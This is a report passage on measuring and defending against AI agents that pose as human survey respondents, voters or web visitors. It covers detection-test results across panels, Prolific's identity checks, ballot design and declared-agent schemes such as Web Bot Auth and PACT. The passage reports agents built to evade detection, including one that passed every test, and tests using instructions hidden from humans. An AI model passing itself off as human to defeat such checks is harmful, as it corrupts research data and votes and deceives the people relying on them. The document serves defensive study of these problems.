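Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, looked for agents on real platforms. They began with 12 tests and kept the five that caught many agents but few of the 211 people who took the survey in person. The most effective test examined typing. Others used instructions visible only to software, or asked for knowledge that few humans have. The table shows how many respondents failed at least one of the five tests.

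| Respondents | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |
| Commercial agents with simple instructions | 100% |
| Agents built to evade detection, without knowledge of the tests | 100% |
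| ChatGPT Atlas with a person helping | 66.7% |
| Agent built with full knowledge of the tests | 0% |

Some of the people who failed were probably not using agents, since pasting in an answer from elsewhere can also cause a failure. Prolific's 6% was not significantly different from the in-person rate.

The agent that escaped detection took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run for a reward of $1. It also skipped the reCAPTCHA test, because its designer didn't want to break any terms of use. Westwood's figure of 5 cents is probably so much lower because it seems to leave out the work of operating the page convincingly. Tchernichovski and Jacoby don't find the high cost very reassuring, because agents have been getting cheaper so fast. If the cost fell sixfold, this agent would nearly break even on a $1 survey, and it may already be profitable in a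 study that pays $10 for half an hour.

A separate preprint, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, covered 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It found agents in 11–16% of Mechanical Turk responses and in 1% or fewer everywhere else. The flagged responses looked more like the work of old-fashioned scripts than of language models. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific funded the study and supplied the detector. Westwood pointed out that outsiders can't inspect it. The detector wrongly flagged none of 124 human surveys, but a test that small can't rule out a false-positive rate of about 2%. Zhang and colleagues, who had no such tie to Prolific, also found that Mechanical Turk was by far the worst and Prolific close to clean. Amazon closed Mechanical Turk on 30 September, according to Amazon Mechanical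 Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026).

Surveys that anyone can join through a public link have much less protection. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a September 2025 survey for which the researchers expected about 60 responses. It received 32 in three weeks, then jumped to 2,334 in the fourth, and the researchers suspected that AI had written most of them.

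### What survey panels have done, and what they still need

Prolific's defences work together much as the forum example suggests. *How Prolific detects bots and AI in online research* (Denison, 2025) says the company checks each new member's identity document against a live video selfie. It later repeats the selfie check without warning and gives members an hour to respond. Members can take only one study at a time and lose their pay if they finish implausibly fast, so an agent can't earn much more per hour than a person. To return, a banned member needs another person's identity documents and has to rejoin a waiting list that admits 13% of applicants.

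In February 2026 Prolific added checks for automated software to every type of question, and it promises researchers double their money back for any response those checks flag. The refund gives Prolific a reason to keep agents out, but it doesn't cover agents that the checks miss. According to NORC, a research organisation, several large panel companies assured their customers after Westwood's study that the problem lay elsewhere, without publishing transparent evidence. AAPOR, the American association of opinion researchers, proposed in its *Summary of changes for membership vote* (2026) that pollsters identify AI-generated responses and state how many human responses each estimate is based on. Pollsters can report that number honestly only if they know their detector's error rates.

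Identity checks can't stop a verified member from using AI. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of participants in one pilot study on Prolific copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. Some may have had innocent reasons, such as translating the question. Typing tests are the only defence here that checks where an answer came from, but Zhang's tests missed a third of the surveys in which a person had helped Atlas.

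The amount of error acceptable in a survey depends on what it measures. If 1% of responses come from agents, they can shift an estimated share by at most about one percentage point. That hardly matters when half the population holds an opinion, but it can change which side appears to lead in a close poll or double the apparent number of people with a rare disease.

A survey panel needs to strictly limit each person to one account and a human pace of work. Each survey needs several tests, which should change too often for anyone to build an agent that passes them. The panel should also delay payment. For a member who earns $10 a day, a month's delay works like a $300 deposit that nobody has to pay upfront, although it will hurt people who need their pay quickly. A single failed test shouldn't end an account. At a false-positive rate of 2.4%, an honest member who takes 100 surveys can expect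 two or three failures. The researcher can drop those responses and still pay for them, and the panel can reserve bans for members who fail much more often.

These checks can also make a survey's sample less representative. Tchernichovski and Jacoby warn that strict verification could bring back the narrow samples that online recruitment had helped researchers avoid. Westwood says harder test questions may screen out people with less education and those who speak English as a second language. For an important estimate, it may be better to pay for a sample drawn from postal addresses, because one operator can't sign up a thousand times.

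### One ballot per person

Even a small fee is the wrong defence for a vote, because a vote is supposed to give everyone an equal say and a fee gives more say to those who can pay more often. The United States banned poll taxes in federal elections in 1964, after southern states had long used them to keep Black and poor citizens from voting.

A fee also deters honest voters more readily than attackers. One ballot almost never decides the result, so an honest voter gains little from casting it and may not bother if it costs 50 cents, whereas an attacker who casts enough false ballots controls the result. The fee would have to be $500 per ballot to deter an attack on a result worth $1 million with the earlier margin of 2,000 votes. A deposit is no better, since an undetected cheat gets it back. SMS verification acts as a hidden fee of about 10 cents for a British number, and gives extra votes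 to people with extra phones.

The result of a vote is reliable only if false ballots are clearly fewer than the winning margin, and the same limit applies to honest voters who are wrongly blocked. A detector that wrongly blocked 1% of 100,000 voters would remove 1,000 ballots. If the margin is 500 and the blocked voters lean one way, because they are older or use screen readers, the detector could change the winner. If the ballots are secret, organisers can't correct this afterwards because they no longer know which ones to restore or remove.

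A vote should therefore rely on proof of personhood, with free enrolment and either one issuer or a check for duplicates shared between issuers. People without a passport or smartphone need a way to enrol in person. Detection can pick out suspicious registrations for a human to review before voting begins, but it shouldn't reject ballots automatically and isn't needed on the ballot page.

For a small vote, such as a forum's choice of moderators, an account-age rule may be enough. If only accounts older than the announcement can vote, an attacker can't respond to it by creating new voters. Newcomers miss one vote, and nobody else is affected. The rule fails if an attacker already has a stock of old accounts, so it suits votes that nobody would spend months planning to rig.

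### A declared entrance for agents

Many agents don't need to pass as people. A site can give them a separate access route, where they declare that they are agents and follow different rules. With Web Bot Auth, an operator publishes a public key and its agents sign each request with the matching private key. Cloudflare describes this as a way for crawlers to identify themselves that prevents others from impersonating them. An honest operator then doesn't have to rely on a detector to recognise its agent as harmless, and the site can set a limit for that operator.

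Signatures also make paid crawling practical, because a site can quote a price to a crawler that identifies itself, as in x402. At a tenth of a cent per page, crawling a million pages would cost $1,000.

A signature that identifies a large company reveals little about its customers, but a person who runs their own agent might not want every site to recognise it. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) discusses limiting how often agents visit without tracking the people behind them. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system that lets a site separate wanted from unwanted bots without tying a request to a particular sender. According to the April version, a site can still limit each agent's requests, but the anonymity prevents it from keeping a list of banned agents or reviewing what a particular agent has done.

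In June 2026 Cloudflare announced a related plan with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify, called Private Access Control Tokens (PACT). A site that has good reason to believe a user is a person would give that user's browser anonymous tokens. The browser could pass one to another site as evidence that a human is involved, and neither site could use it to track the user across the web. People would see fewer CAPTCHAs.

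Mozilla (2026) compares PACT with two earlier schemes. Google's Web Environment Integrity, abandoned in 2023, would have certified the visitor's browser, operating system and device. Sites could then have refused any browser they hadn't approved, making it almost impossible to launch a new browser. Apple's Private Access Tokens, in use since 2022, give each user a limited batch of one-time tokens that don't link visits. Mozilla thinks Apple's scheme gets a lot right but has subtler problems.

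Manic (2026) reports in *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* that PACT was still not in use at the end of July, and that sites now have to check separately whether a visitor is a person and whether an agent is allowed in. A PACT token would only partly establish that a visitor is a person. It would show that some other site trusts the user, but an agent working in that user's browser could presumably present the same token. Its value would also depend on how hard it is to open a fake account at the sites that issue tokens. Unless those sites compared their users, one person could collect tokens from several of them, so PACT wouldn't enforce a limit of one account per person.

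None of these schemes gives a dishonest operator a reason to declare an agent. A survey firm won't pay for a response that carries a bot's signature, and readers would ignore a restaurant review that carried one. In both cases the operator earns money only if somebody believes a person is behind the account, so the operator will keep passing the agent off as human.

If most harmless agents move to the declared entrance, agents will make up a smaller share of visitors at the human entrance, and a larger share of the detector's alarms there will be false, as shown in the earlier false-positive table. A site that opens an entrance for agents should therefore recheck the detector's cut-off at the human entrance, or most of the visitors it turns away there will be people.
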